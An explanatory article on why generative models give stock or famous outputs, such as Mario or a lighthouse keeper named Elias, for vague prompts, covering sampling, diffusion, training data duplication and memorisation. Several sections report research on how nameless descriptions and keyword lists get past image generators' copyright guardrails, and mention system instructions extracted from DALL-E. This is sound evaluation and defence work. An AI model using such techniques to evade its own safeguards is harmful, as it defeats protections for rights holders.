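# Why generative models answer vague requests with famous or stock examples

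## How a model answers a request that leaves details out

Generative models are neural networks that learn from a large collection of text or images and then produce new text or images. Most people direct them with a prompt, a short written request that usually leaves out many details. The models fill in those details, often in the same way each time. A user who types "video game plumber" into an image generator will probably get Mario, the moustached hero of Nintendo's games. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the models tested produced him. A user who types "write a story" into a chatbot has a good chance of getting one with a lighthouse, often with a keeper named Elias. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) found a lighthouse in 51.2% of 20,000 stories from four language models.

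Both requests are underspecified. They leave details open, so many different outputs would satisfy them. The model's default is whatever it supplies for an open detail. Underspecification differs from the kind of ambiguity in which the words have two readings. *Is the Elephant Flying?* (2022) gives examples of both. "An elephant and a bird flying" has ambiguous syntax, since the elephant may or may not be flying, and "a picture of cricket" could mean the insect or the game. "Doctor talking to a nurse" has only one reading but leaves the sex of both people open.

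### Why a model must fill the gaps

A picture that shows a plumber from head to foot has to show what he has on his feet, even if the description doesn't mention shoes. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, argue that any description of reasonable length omits a great deal of visual information. Some of it is too ordinary to mention, such as the fact that people wear clothes; Hutchinson and colleagues call these unmarked defaults. Some follows from the event, as "a monkey cutting a cake" implies something to cut with. Some depends on where the writer lives, such as what counts as breakfast and which side of a car has the steering wheel. Descriptions also usually leave out viewpoint and visual style, though every picture has both.

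A model has fewer details to fill in when it writes text, since a story can end without mentioning the hero's eye colour. But the story still needs a first word, and it will probably need a person and a place.

*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025), a study of the image generator Midjourney, notes that such systems always produce an output, even for words they never learned. For example, the Tagalog word "pagpag", which refers to a dish of scavenged leftovers, may produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face. The paper uses the term "default images" only for pictures like this one, which appear in near-identical form for unrelated prompts that the model does not recognise. The ordinary sense of a default is broader and also covers prompts made up entirely of words the model has processed thousands of times, such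 as "video game plumber".

### A request as a set of probabilities

Lecture notes from MIT restate the question "how to generate an image of a dog?" as a problem of sampling from a probability distribution. For a model that takes prompts, the distribution is conditional, written p(output | prompt), which means that the probability the model gives each possible output depends on the prompt.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model has learned to assign 60% of the probability for the prompt "video game plumber" to pictures of Mario and 40% to ordinary plumbers of various ages and builds. Faithful sampling, which draws each output as often as its probability implies, would produce Mario six times in ten. A system that always returned the mode, meaning the most probable output or kind of output, would produce Mario every time.

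A single Mario is therefore weak evidence of which system produced it. The faithful system would produce four in a row about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), and the chance drops below 1% only at ten in a row. The mode also doesn't need a majority. If Mario had only 10% and a hundred different-looking plumbers shared the remaining 90% equally, each of them would have 0.9%, and Mario would still be the most probable figure. A well-known character has this advantage over a category whose members all look different.

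### How a language model picks words

A language model builds its output one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model is given the words "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The program draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An early word therefore shapes everything after it, so a story that opens on a lighthouse is far more likely to include a keeper.

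The program could also take the most probable word every time instead of drawing one at random. Jurafsky and Martin call this greedy decoding and describe the resulting text as generic and often repetitive. Plain random sampling picks odd words often enough to spoil sentences, because each is improbable but there are many of them. Temperature is the usual compromise. The network gives each word a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a number τ, the temperature, before applying softmax favors the likeliest words if τ is below 1 and evens out the probabilities if τ is above 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the top word's probability rises from 0.44 at τ = 1 to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1, while at τ = 10 the four words are almost equally likely.

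The same arithmetic applies to the plumber if a language model has to settle on Mario or someone else in a single word. Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

| Temperature | Mario | Ordinary plumber |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

A procedure is mode-seeking if it produces the most probable outputs more often than their share of the distribution. Sampling at a low temperature is the simplest example. The model's knowledge is the same in all four rows of the table, so a user who saw only the last row would be wrong to conclude that the model had never learned about ordinary plumbers.

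### How a diffusion model turns noise into a picture

Many of the best-known image generators work by diffusion. In training, a program adds random noise to a captioned picture, and the network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. Training tries to minimize the loss, which *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) gives as the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and gives the network the user's prompt in place of the caption. It runs the network repeatedly, removing a little of the estimated noise each time.

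Flow matching is a close relative of the basic method. When the picture is still mostly noise, the network's output in flow matching points towards the average of all the clean images that are consistent with the noisy one and with the prompt (*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, 2026). Each step moves the picture a short way in that direction, and then the network computes a new direction.

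At the first step, the target is roughly a blurred average of everything that fits the prompt. Each step shrinks the set of clean pictures that could lie behind the remaining noise, and the average shifts with it, until the set holds only Marios or only other plumbers. The final picture therefore shows one or the other, not a blend. If the program adds no fresh randomness along the way, the starting noise alone determines which. A perfectly trained model with the 60/40 distribution would produce Mario from about six in ten starting points.

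*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes image generation as running from coarse to fine, and the model seems to fill in missing details in that order. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the image model's internal activity at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. Its accuracy stayed roughly level across the three steps for details stated in the prompt, but tended to rise for details the prompt left out. Among the latter, accuracy improved little after step 6 for object placement, lighting and viewpoint, but much more for textures, clothing, hair, colours and the exact identity of objects. A late improvement is only weak evidence that a detail was undecided until then, because the language model may have missed it earlier.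 Early correct answers are stronger evidence, and show that the activity at step 6 already held information that was still too blurred to see in the picture.

*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about where in the network an image model fills in missing details. The prompt "a photo of flowers", for example, leaves the model to choose a colour, a shape and a background. The researchers generated images from vague prompts such as "a photo of a person" and used a separate classifier to label the results, for instance as male or female. They then tested how well a simple statistical probe could predict the label from each layer of the model. Predictions were best from self-attention layers, where parts of the picture exchange information, and worse from cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt. Because prediction alone would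 not show that the self-attention layers determine these details, the researchers also pushed the activity of two to four of them along the direction the probe had found. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, this cut a measure of gender imbalance from 0.564 to 0.087, where zero means a match with the intended mix. Filling in missing details and following the prompt therefore appear to be partly separate operations.

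### What each stage of training aims at

Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a modern language model into four stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue any text but hasn't been trained specifically to carry out requests. The other three stages are called post-training. Instruction tuning trains the model to imitate good responses to instructions. In preference alignment, people or another language model choose between two responses, and the model is trained to produce responses like the chosen ones. The last stage uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics.

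These stages have different objectives. Pretraining pushes the model's probabilities towards the proportions in the data. Suppose 60% of the training examples that fit the plumber prompt are Mario, and the model assigns him probability q. Its average loss is then −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), which is lowest, at 0.67, when q is exactly 0.6. At q = 0.99 the loss is 1.85, and at q = 1 it is infinite, because the model would assign zero probability to ordinary plumbers even though the data contains them. The standard objective forces a model to put some probability wherever the data has any, a tendency Lai and colleagues call mode covering. Diffusion models are trained to estimate noise instead, but this training is also meant to recover the distribution of the data.

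A model only approximates its data, so something that makes up 60% of the data may not make up exactly 60% of the model's output. But this objective doesn't favour Mario beyond his share of the data. Preference alignment instead raises the probability of responses that raters chose over others, whether or not the result matches the proportions found in human work. Diffusion models can also be trained this way, using pairs of pictures instead of pairs of texts.

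### Three kinds of default

Mario is a famous exemplar, a widely known character who stands in for a whole category. The same happens with real people. Zaleska and colleagues mention that image models consistently respond to the prompt "USA President" with a single man, such as Donald Trump.

A prototype is the typical member of a category, and it need not be a specific individual. When the prompt "doctor talking to a nurse" produces a male doctor and a female nurse, neither is an identifiable person. The ordinary plumbers who make up 40% of the toy example may well have a prototype too, such as a middle-aged man in overalls with a wrench, so the plumbers left after removing Mario would not necessarily be varied.

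Elias the lighthouse keeper is a stock default, a recurring output that is neither famous nor common in human work. Hamilton and Mimno found that his name and his lighthouse are rare in published novels and in the training data they could inspect. He was not famous either. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (2026), the software engineer Daniel May found on Google Trends that people did not search for the full name until late 2025, when chatbots were already writing about him. Fame alone may therefore explain Mario but not Elias.

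### Copying and sameness

Memorisation means reproducing a particular training example closely enough for someone to recognise the copy. Jain and colleagues distinguish a verbatim form from a template form, in which the new image copies the composition and structure of one or more training images. Detecting either form requires comparing the output with the training data. Mode collapse means repeatedly giving nearly the same output when many are possible, and detecting it requires comparing the outputs with one another.

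The term mode collapse comes from generative adversarial networks, an older type of image model in which one network makes pictures and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Its usage has since drifted, and Hamilton and Mimno define it as overfitting to a small set of samples during training. That definition includes a cause, and because the cause is still in dispute, it is safer to define the term only by the model's output.

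Memorisation and collapse can occur together. Different starting noise normally leads a diffusion model to different pictures, but Jain and colleagues note that a memorised prompt produces much the same picture every time. Either fault can also occur without the other. In the plumber example, if every Mario in the 60% were a copy of one poster, the model would have memorised the poster without collapsing, because it would still draw ordinary plumbers four times in ten. If it drew Mario every time, but always in a new pose and setting, it would have collapsed onto one character without copying any picture. The second case is closer to what image models do with famous characters, which He and colleagues compare to general concepts that can appear in many poses, sizes and variations. A model that samples faithfully, drawing Mario 60% of the time and making a new picture each time, has neither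 fault, even though most users would see Mario.

The toy example doesn't explain why Mario's share is 60% or why it rises to nearly 100%. The 60% may have little to do with how many plumbers in video games, or in pictures generally, are Mario. In a language model, low temperature can produce the rise to nearly 100%. In an image model, the rise may come from classifier-free guidance, a sampling method that pushes the picture towards what the prompt makes distinctive. In either kind of model, it may also come from post-training.

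## Generic prompts that return famous characters

In the winter of 2023–24, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film illustrator Reid Southen found that image generators would produce famous characters from short descriptions that didn't name them. According to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3 can generate copyrighted motifs without explicit prompt*, OpenAI's image model DALL-E 3 returned SpongeBob SquarePants for "animated sponge", Mario for "video game Italian", and C-3PO from *Star Wars* for "golden droid from a classic sci-fi movie".

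These prompts differ in how many answers they allow. Hardly anyone could name a second golden droid from a classic science-fiction film, so C-3PO is close to being the only right answer. SpongeBob has no famous rivals either, but an artist could easily invent another cartoon sponge. "Video game Italian" is the most informative of the prompts because it doesn't mention plumbing, a cap or a moustache, and it fits other characters, such as Ezio Auditore, the Florentine hero of *Assassin's Creed II*.

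### The early trials

*Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, an article by Marcus and Southen in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes a longer series of trials, mostly with a test version of Midjourney v6. Prompts that named neither a film nor a character produced Darth Vader, Luke Skywalker and many others, and within two weeks Marcus and Southen had hundreds of examples from films and games. The single word "screencap" produced pictures that closely resembled frames from particular films. In DALL-E 3, "animated toys" produced many trademarked characters. The default for a vague request can therefore be several famous characters, as with toys, or just one, as with Mario for plumbers.

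Marcus and Southen looked for such cases and reported the ones they found, so their trials can't be used to estimate how often the effect occurs. But it was easy to reproduce, and within two days of the first report other users got similar pictures with other trademarks and in other languages.

For the Tom's Hardware article *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot*, the journalist Avram Piltch tried six services and included neutral prompts such as "outer space bounty hunter". In one counterexample, he typed "draw highlander" into ChatGPT, expecting the immortal swordsman from the film *Highlander*, and got a generic Scottish clan warrior. The word also has an ordinary meaning with a familiar look, so ChatGPT may have drawn a prototype instead of a famous exemplar. But its safeguards may have blocked the film's hero, since it was the only one of the six services that made it hard to get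 Mickey Mouse, Bugs Bunny or Darth Vader by name.

Safeguards affected the results for the sponge, the Italian and the droid. Marcus and Southen made those pictures in Microsoft Designer, which ran DALL-E 3 without ChatGPT's safety features. The Decoder notes that the same prompts in ChatGPT, which used the same model, produced pictures that raised no copyright problem.

ChatGPT's protection had gaps, though. A user called NLeseul asked it for video game concept art of a plumber exploring mysterious pipes full of treasure, and got a man who had little in common with Mario except a red cap. When NLeseul then asked for the character to look into the camera, ChatGPT drew Mario. The second request added nothing about who the plumber was. It probably just meant the model had to show his face, which was one more detail to fill in.

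### The archaeologist with a bullwhip

In March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, which Axios' *ChatGPT's new image generator blurs copyright lines* (2025) described as more powerful and less restricted than its predecessors. Soon afterwards, users of the forum Hacker News argued about a picture it had made of "an archeologist adventurer who wears a hat and uses a bullwhip". The result looked like Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. One commenter, MgB2, called it essentially a copy of a promotional photo and pointed out that the prompt left much open, including the archaeologist's sex and ethnicity, the period and the kind of hat.

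Others replied that anybody playing charades would have guessed Indiana Jones. But at least one reader who knew the films well had not thought of him, and had pictured a chubby man in spectacles and safari clothes, swinging his whip like a lion tamer. Guessing whom a description refers to is also a different task from drawing somebody who fits it, because a person can recognise the allusion and still draw someone new.

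Another commenter, sothatsit, reported that asking for an "Indian female" archaeologist was enough to get an entirely new character. This shows that the model could draw other archaeologists with whips, but not that it would do so without the two added words, which rule out Harrison Ford.

### What systems did in 2026

The best recent figures come from Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, a study from Sony's AI research group. In March 2026 they ran 1,809 prompts through fourteen image generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4 and Nano Banana. The prompts covered 201 fictional characters, celebrities and company logos. Some prompts named the subject. For the others, a language model described the subject without naming it, using about 30 words, about 60 words, or a list of up to 50 keywords.

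Prompts that named a character, celebrity or logo produced a recognisable version of it about 50% of the time, averaged over fourteen systems. The rate was still 27–28% when the prompt gave a description without the name, and the length of the description made almost no difference. The systems blocked only 7–8% of the prompts that left out the name.

The kind of subject mattered far more than the length of the prompt. Prompts that didn't name the subject gave a recognisable result nearly half the time for superheroes and villains, a little over a quarter of the time for video game characters, and 7–8% of the time for celebrities. The wording probably explains part of the difference. The keywords for Wonder Woman include a golden lasso, a tiara and Amazonian armour, a combination that fits nobody else. A short description of Daniel Craig, the James Bond actor, includes short dark hair, blue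 eyes and a strong jaw, which many actors have. Hoag and colleagues note that developers may also have taken steps to keep real faces out.

A system that blocks many requests can still default to famous characters when it answers the rest. For 60-word descriptions of superheroes and villains, GPT Image 1 blocked 37% of requests and produced something recognisable in 29%, or nearly half of those it did not block. Other differences between systems are harder to attribute to blocking. Keyword lists for video game characters gave a recognisable result 51% of the time in Imagen 4 but 10% of the time in Amazon's Nova Canvas, which blocked only 15% of them. Either Nova Canvas has a weaker tendency to produce famous characters or Amazon steers it away from them in some less visible way.

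All these rates are rough. The automatic detector was right about 68% of the time on a test set, and it tended to find protected material where there was none. It also counted any character, celebrity or logo, even if it wasn't the one described. The prompts all started from a particular subject, so most are much more specific than "video game plumber". The rates therefore measure how often a description produces its subject, which is at best a rough upper limit on what happens when a user has no one in mind. The tests also predate OpenAI's next image model, gpt-image-2, which came out on 21 April 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?*).

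### How CopyCat keeps score

The study by He and colleagues, known as CopyCat after its code, is older but gives more detail on which words produce a character. It covers 50 characters, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Doraemon, from 18 studios and subsidiaries. The researchers tested five image generators (Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DeepFloyd IF and DALL-E 3) and one video generator, VideoFusion. They use the term "indirect anchor" for a word or description that produces a character without naming it. They took most of their measurements on Playground v2.5, which they chose for its image quality.

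Their main score, DETECT, is a count. The model makes one picture for each character C, and a judge d returns 1 if C is recognisable in it and 0 if not:

DETECT = Σ d(C, picture made for C)

The sum runs over all 50 characters, so the score lies between 0 and 50. The judge is GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. It receives the picture without the intended character's name and has to identify any copyrighted character in it. Giving it the name made it less accurate.

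A system could reach a perfect DETECT of zero by returning blank pictures, so the other score, CONS, measures consistency with what the user presumably wanted. GPT-4 first names each character's general traits, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse, and the researchers check them. A separate model then gives the probability that the answer to "Does this figure show a cartoon mouse?" is yes. CONS is the average of these probabilities over the 50 characters. For scale, Playground v2.5 scored 0.74 when prompted with the characters' correct names, and 0.33 after the researchers replaced three letters in each name at random.

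When prompted with the characters' names, the model produced about 30 of the 50 characters, or 60%. This is the baseline for the other prompts, since a description is unlikely to produce a character that the name doesn't. With 60-word descriptions that left out the name, the model produced about 24, or 48%, but this figure depends on which descriptions are used. The researchers had GPT-4 write 100 descriptions of each character and ranked them by how close they were to the name in the model's text encoder, the component that turns words into lists of numbers. The closest descriptions produced 24 characters, and the most distant produced 16.

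Five well-chosen keywords that never mention the character's name generated almost as many characters as paragraph-long descriptions. In one comparison, keywords generated 19.67 characters on average and descriptions generated 21, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The keywords generated about two thirds as many characters as the names did.

### Which words bring a character out

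To find those keywords, the researchers asked GPT-4 for 50 words or phrases connected with each character, then compared three methods for picking out the strongest ones.

Embedding similarity ranks keywords using the image model's own text encoder, which represents each keyword and each name as a vector. The ranking is based on the cosine of the angle between the keyword's vector and the name's, which is 1 when they point the same way. The idea is that a keyword whose vector is close to that of "Mario" should have a similar effect on the picture.

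Co-occurrence is the number of documents in a large collection that contain both the keyword and the character's name. It is measured without the model, using text of the kind the model may have learned from. He et al. counted co-occurrences in LAION-2B, an enormous set of captioned pictures from the web, and in three collections of plain text. As a baseline, they also used a language model's list of the words most associated with the character.

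For most list lengths, the most effective keywords were those chosen by their co-occurrence with a character's name in LAION captions. He and colleagues think this is because image models commonly train on captioned pictures like LAION's and not on plain text alone. Captions contain the words that appear next to a picture of Mario, whereas a web page about Mario may discuss his sales figures. The explanation fits the result, but they did not test it by training a model on different captions.

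Longer keyword lists produced more characters. The top 20 LAION keywords produced more than the 60-word descriptions did, and in a separate comparison, 50 hand-picked keywords produced nearly 30 characters, about as many as the characters' names did. So more detail does not in itself move a model away from a famous default. Adding "Indian female" to the archaeologist prompt worked because it contradicts Indiana Jones, but adding a red cap and blue overalls to "video game plumber" would make Mario more likely.

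The results were surprisingly sensitive to how names were spelled. Changing one letter cut the count from about 30 to 8, and changing three cut it to 1. A user who misspells Mario's name may therefore not get him, even though asking for a plumber from a video game produces him.

The keywords vary in how generic they are. "Videogame, plumber", which consistently produced Mario, contains only ordinary words. But every method in the study favors words that evoke the character, and some of those words identify it outright. *Prompt-Character Divergence* (Wang and Haverals) publishes a few keyword lists drawn from LAION by the CopyCat recipe. The list for Batman is "dark, batmobile, black, Batarang, night", and one for Sonic the Hedgehog includes "Sega" and "Sonic boom". Anyone who types such a list already has the character in mind. The CopyCat counts are therefore good evidence that blocking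 names will not stop a determined user, but much weaker evidence of how often famous characters appear by accident.

### Asking for a plumber and avoiding Mario

He and colleagues also tried to get rid of the characters without changing the models. One approach was prompt rewriting, in which a language model alters the request before the image model receives it. OpenAI already did this for DALL-E 3. The researchers imitated it by giving GPT-4 instructions that users had extracted from the DALL-E system, adapted to stress that GPT-4 should describe a different character. The rewritten version of the prompt "Mario" removed the name but kept most of the indirect anchors, describing a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls.

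The other approach was a negative prompt, text that tells the image model what to steer away from. The researchers tried several, alone and together with rewriting. These are the averages of three runs on Playground v2.5, where the user's request was the character's name:

| Negative prompt | DETECT, name as prompt | CONS, name as prompt | DETECT, rewritten prompt | CONS, rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
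| None | 30.33 | 0.75 | 14.33 | 0.80 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.33 | 0.74 | 17.33 | 0.80 |
| Character's name | 23.67 | 0.76 | 7.67 | 0.81 |
| Name and 5 LAION keywords | 20.67 | 0.75 | 5.00 | 0.81 |
| Name, 5 LAION keywords and 5 embedding keywords | 20.67 | 0.72 | 4.33 | 0.81 |

Rewriting alone cut the count from about 30 to 14. Failed rewrites contained more of the top five LAION keywords than successful ones (0.667 on average, compared with 0.387), as one would expect if those words steer the model toward the character. The phrase "copyrighted character" had no effect as a negative prompt, perhaps because it describes a legal status rather than an appearance. The character's name worked much better, and combining the name with keywords cut the count to about 4.

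CONS changed little throughout and rose slightly with rewriting. When the request was for Mickey Mouse, the pictures still showed a cartoon mouse, but usually a different one. The same combination also worked on the other open models. The number of characters generated fell from 33 to 1.67 on Stable Diffusion XL and from 33.67 to 2 on DeepFloyd IF, but only from 28.33 to 11.33 on VideoFusion. DALL-E 3 did not accept negative prompts from users. OpenAI's protections blocked the characters' names, but some 60-word descriptions still produced the characters.

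The table assumes the user typed a character's name. A more relevant test for users who never mentioned the character put a nameless description in the prompt and the character's name in the negative prompt. This cut the count from 21 to 10.33, with no loss of CONS. For five LAION keywords, the count fell from 19.67 to 12.33. To do this, a working system would first have to guess which character was about to appear. A language model that did this screening flagged about 94% of 200 character descriptions and wrongly flagged about 3% of 200 ordinary prompts. Those descriptions were detailed, so the figures don't measure how it would treat a two-word request.

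These numbers are imprecise because GPT-4V makes mistakes. On a sample of 200 pictures, it agreed with the majority of six human judges, all authors of the study, 82.5% of the time. At that error rate, it would misjudge almost nine pictures in every set of 50. A drop from 30 characters to 4 is much too large to come from such errors, but the difference between 5.00 and 4.33 means very little. The newest model tested dates from early 2024. The Sony tests make it unlikely that the effect has disappeared since then, although they used different prompts and a different detector, so the percentages are not comparable.

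### How much comes from the prompt

A count of Marios doesn't reveal whether Mario came from the user's words or from the model's habits. Wang and Haverals, who presented their work in the Creative AI track of the NeurIPS conference in 2025, propose a measure meant to separate the two. They use an encoder that turns both pictures and text into vectors, so that a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. Prompt–Character Divergence, or PC-D, is the difference between two cosines:

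PC-D = cos(picture, character's name) − cos(picture, prompt)

Suppose a picture scores 0.30 against "Mario" and 0.35 against the user's prompt. Its PC-D is −0.05. If another picture from the same prompt scores 0.36 against "Mario" and 0.32 against the prompt, its PC-D is +0.04, and it is closer to Mario than the prompt accounts for. Most real values in the study were negative, so the useful comparison is with other pictures from the same model. A companion measure, name proximity, is the cosine between the prompt and the name.

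Wang and Haverals tested ten characters on Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd IF, with 20 prompts per character, for 600 pictures in all. Three people judged whether each picture resembled the intended character. The researchers then split each model's pictures at the median of both measures. For DeepFloyd IF, this gave the following rates of resemblance:

| | Prompt far from the name | Prompt close to the name |
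|---|---|---|
| High PC-D | 76.7% of 43 pictures | 77.2% of 57 pictures |
| Low PC-D | 19.0% of 58 pictures | 21.4% of 42 pictures |

In the column totals, the character appeared in 44% of pictures from prompts far from the name and 54% of pictures from prompts close to it, a small gap. Wang and Haverals call the top left cell "model-driven risk" because they think those prompts were vague and the model supplied the character by itself.

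Wang and Haverals's own examples cast doubt on that reading. The lowest name proximity they list for Mario, 0.057, belongs to a prompt about a mustachioed plumber in a red cap with an emblem, blue overalls and a matching red shirt, among pipes, coins and brick blocks. The prompt describes Mario completely but scores low because it is a long sentence, while the list with "batmobile" in it scores 0.644 for Batman. They acknowledge that the measure underrates prose descriptions, so some of the supposedly vague prompts were actually specific.

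The contrast between the rows is also less informative than it looks, because PC-D includes the picture's similarity to the character's name, so pictures with a high PC-D should look like the character more often. PC-D's correlation with the human judgments was between 0.51 and 0.65, while a vision-language model that rated the resemblance directly reached 0.89 at best. Ten regular users of image generators did find PC-D more helpful than such ratings for understanding how a model behaves (4.3 versus 2.9 out of 5). PC-D may be useful for flagging pictures to check, but it can't be used to determine how much the user contributed to a picture of Mario.

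Batman, Spider-Man, Pikachu and Tinker Bell are all world-famous, but the first two appeared in about 77% of their pictures and the other two in only 20–22%. The Sony study also found superheroes the easiest subjects to elicit without naming them. Wang and Haverals report that the characters' frequency in the training data did not explain the gap, but with only ten characters, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

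## The case that repeated training data is the cause

The simplest explanation for why the model draws Mario is that it has learned which pictures go with which words, and on the web the words "video game plumber" go with Mario. He can be rare in the training set as a whole and still make up most of the pictures that fit the prompt. Suppose a training set has two billion captioned pictures, and 100,000 of them, or one in 20,000, show Mario. If only 167,000 pictures fit the words "video game plumber", including all the pictures of Mario, then he appears in about 60% of them, as in the toy example.

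This explanation needs no special mechanism, because pretraining is meant to make a model match the proportions in its data. It would account for models from different companies producing the same character, if they all learned from similar collections of web pictures. It also fits the CopyCat finding that words from Mario's captions work best at getting models to generate him. It suggests removing the repeated pictures from the training data as a remedy. Whether that would work depends on whether the model is copying one picture that occurs many times or has learned a character from many different pictures.

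### How repetition adds weight

Training adds up the model's errors over the whole training set, so a picture that occurs 100 times counts 100 times. *TACO* (2026) notes that a specific caption can also strengthen the link between a picture and the words that retrieve it.

López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, work out the consequences for an ideal denoiser, meaning a network that has reduced its training error as far as possible. Given a noisy picture x, the ideal denoiser estimates the clean one as a weighted average of the training pictures x₁, x₂ and so on:

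estimate = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the noisy picture and a training picture, and σ is the amount of noise. Nearby training pictures get more weight than distant ones, and the difference grows as the noise falls. A picture that occurs m times in the training data is counted m times in the sum, so it gets m times the weight. A caption also changes how much each training picture counts, so it acts "like a duplication count".

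Suppose 100 training pictures fit the plumber prompt, of which 60 are copies of one Mario poster and 40 show different plumbers. The poster makes up about 60% of the first, blurred average. By the last step, the average contains only one training picture, which is the poster for about 60% of starting points.

If the 60 copies were instead 60 different pictures of Mario, the early steps would barely change, because the average would still be mostly red cap and blue overalls. The model would still produce Mario 60% of the time, but each picture only 1% of the time. How often Mario occurs in the data therefore determines how often the model produces him, whether or not any single picture is repeated.

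An ideal denoiser can only return training pictures. Real networks only approximate one, which is why they can draw Mario in a new pose. López Amado and colleagues tested how repetition affects a real network by training one on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny photographs, after repeating 64 of them between 2 and 800 times each. Of 50,000 generated pictures, 16,605 (33%) were copies of the repeated ones, which made up only about a fifth of the training set. This small model took no prompts and used no guidance, so heavy repetition alone seems able to make a picture appear more often in the output than in the training data.

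Lightly repeated pictures, by contrast, appeared less often than their share of the training data would predict. In a second experiment, with about 10,000 training pictures, no added picture appeared among 100,000 samples unless it had occurred about eight times in training. Sampling directly from the training data would have produced a picture with four copies dozens of times. The first few repeats also increased a picture's stability the most. López Amado and colleagues measured stability by repeatedly feeding the network its own output at a fixed noise level and finding the highest level at which the picture survived. That level was 0.14 for pictures that occurred once and above 1 for those that occurred eight times, but it rose by a factor of only 1.38 between 8 and 800 copies.

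A network that underproduces rare pictures and overproduces common ones could turn a 60% share of Marios in its training data into nearly 100% of its output. But these experiments repeated identical pictures in small training sets, which isn't how Mario appears on the web.

### Early searches for copied pictures

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 copies its training pictures. They prompted it with 9,000 random captions from LAION, the web collection used to train it, and searched 12 million of its training pictures for matches. About 170 of the generated pictures, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5 on a similarity measure, and many of these contained obvious copying. The true rate is probably higher, because the search covered less than 0.6% of the training data.

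None of the generated pictures matched the picture whose caption was used as the prompt. Some closely matched other pictures in the collection, which appeared there 34.1 times each on average, compared with 11.6 for a random picture. Certain phrases seemed to trigger these matches. Adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced the same sofa about 20% of the time, presumably because sellers advertise many different prints above that sofa.

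In a test similar to the "video game plumber" case, Somepalli and colleagues started with a prompt for Hokusai's *Great Wave off Kanagawa* and removed words until only "painting" and "wave" remained. All the pictures still had a wave structured like Hokusai's. Here a generic request did return a famous example, plausibly because that single picture has been reproduced so often.

Somepalli and colleagues nevertheless called duplication an incomplete explanation. Models they trained on a few hundred or a few thousand faces copied those faces, even though such small sets were unlikely to contain duplicates. They also pointed out that repeating every picture 1,000 times should make no difference if the number of training updates stays the same. Copying depends on how often a picture occurs relative to the others and on how long training continues.

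In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) looked for copies of training pictures where they were most likely to occur. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 pictures from each, or 175 million in all. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they treated the result as a possible copy and compared it with the training data. They found 94 copies by a strict test of pixel distance, and 109 after adding near-copies they recognised by eye.

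Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, or about one in every million training examples. The search favoured duplicated pictures from the outset, so its results don't measure how much duplication raises the risk. But when Nasr and colleagues tried the captions of the 10,000 most unusual pictures, they found no copies. Google's Imagen did reproduce 3 of the 500 most unusual pictures they tried, each of which occurred only once in its training data, so duplication isn't necessary for copying.

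### What deduplication removes

The obvious response is deduplication, which means removing repeated pictures before training. Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 of the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10 and trained a new model. The number of training pictures reproduced in about a million samples fell from 1,280 to 986. They expected a larger effect in models like Stable Diffusion, where copying was more closely tied to duplication.

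In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) extracted 71 exact copies from Stable Diffusion 1 but only 4 from Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers had deduplicated the training data. Deduplication had less effect on partial copies, the template form of memorisation, which fell from 45 to 21. A typical source of partial copies is a furniture advertisement that a shop has published many times, changing only the carpet. A program that compares whole pictures may not recognise these versions as duplicates.

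Webster also found that, among highly duplicated pictures, those that were copied exactly were more likely to have duplicates with the same caption. Copying therefore seems most likely when the same picture keeps appearing with the same words. Pictures of Mario have many different captions, so they are poor candidates for this kind of copying.

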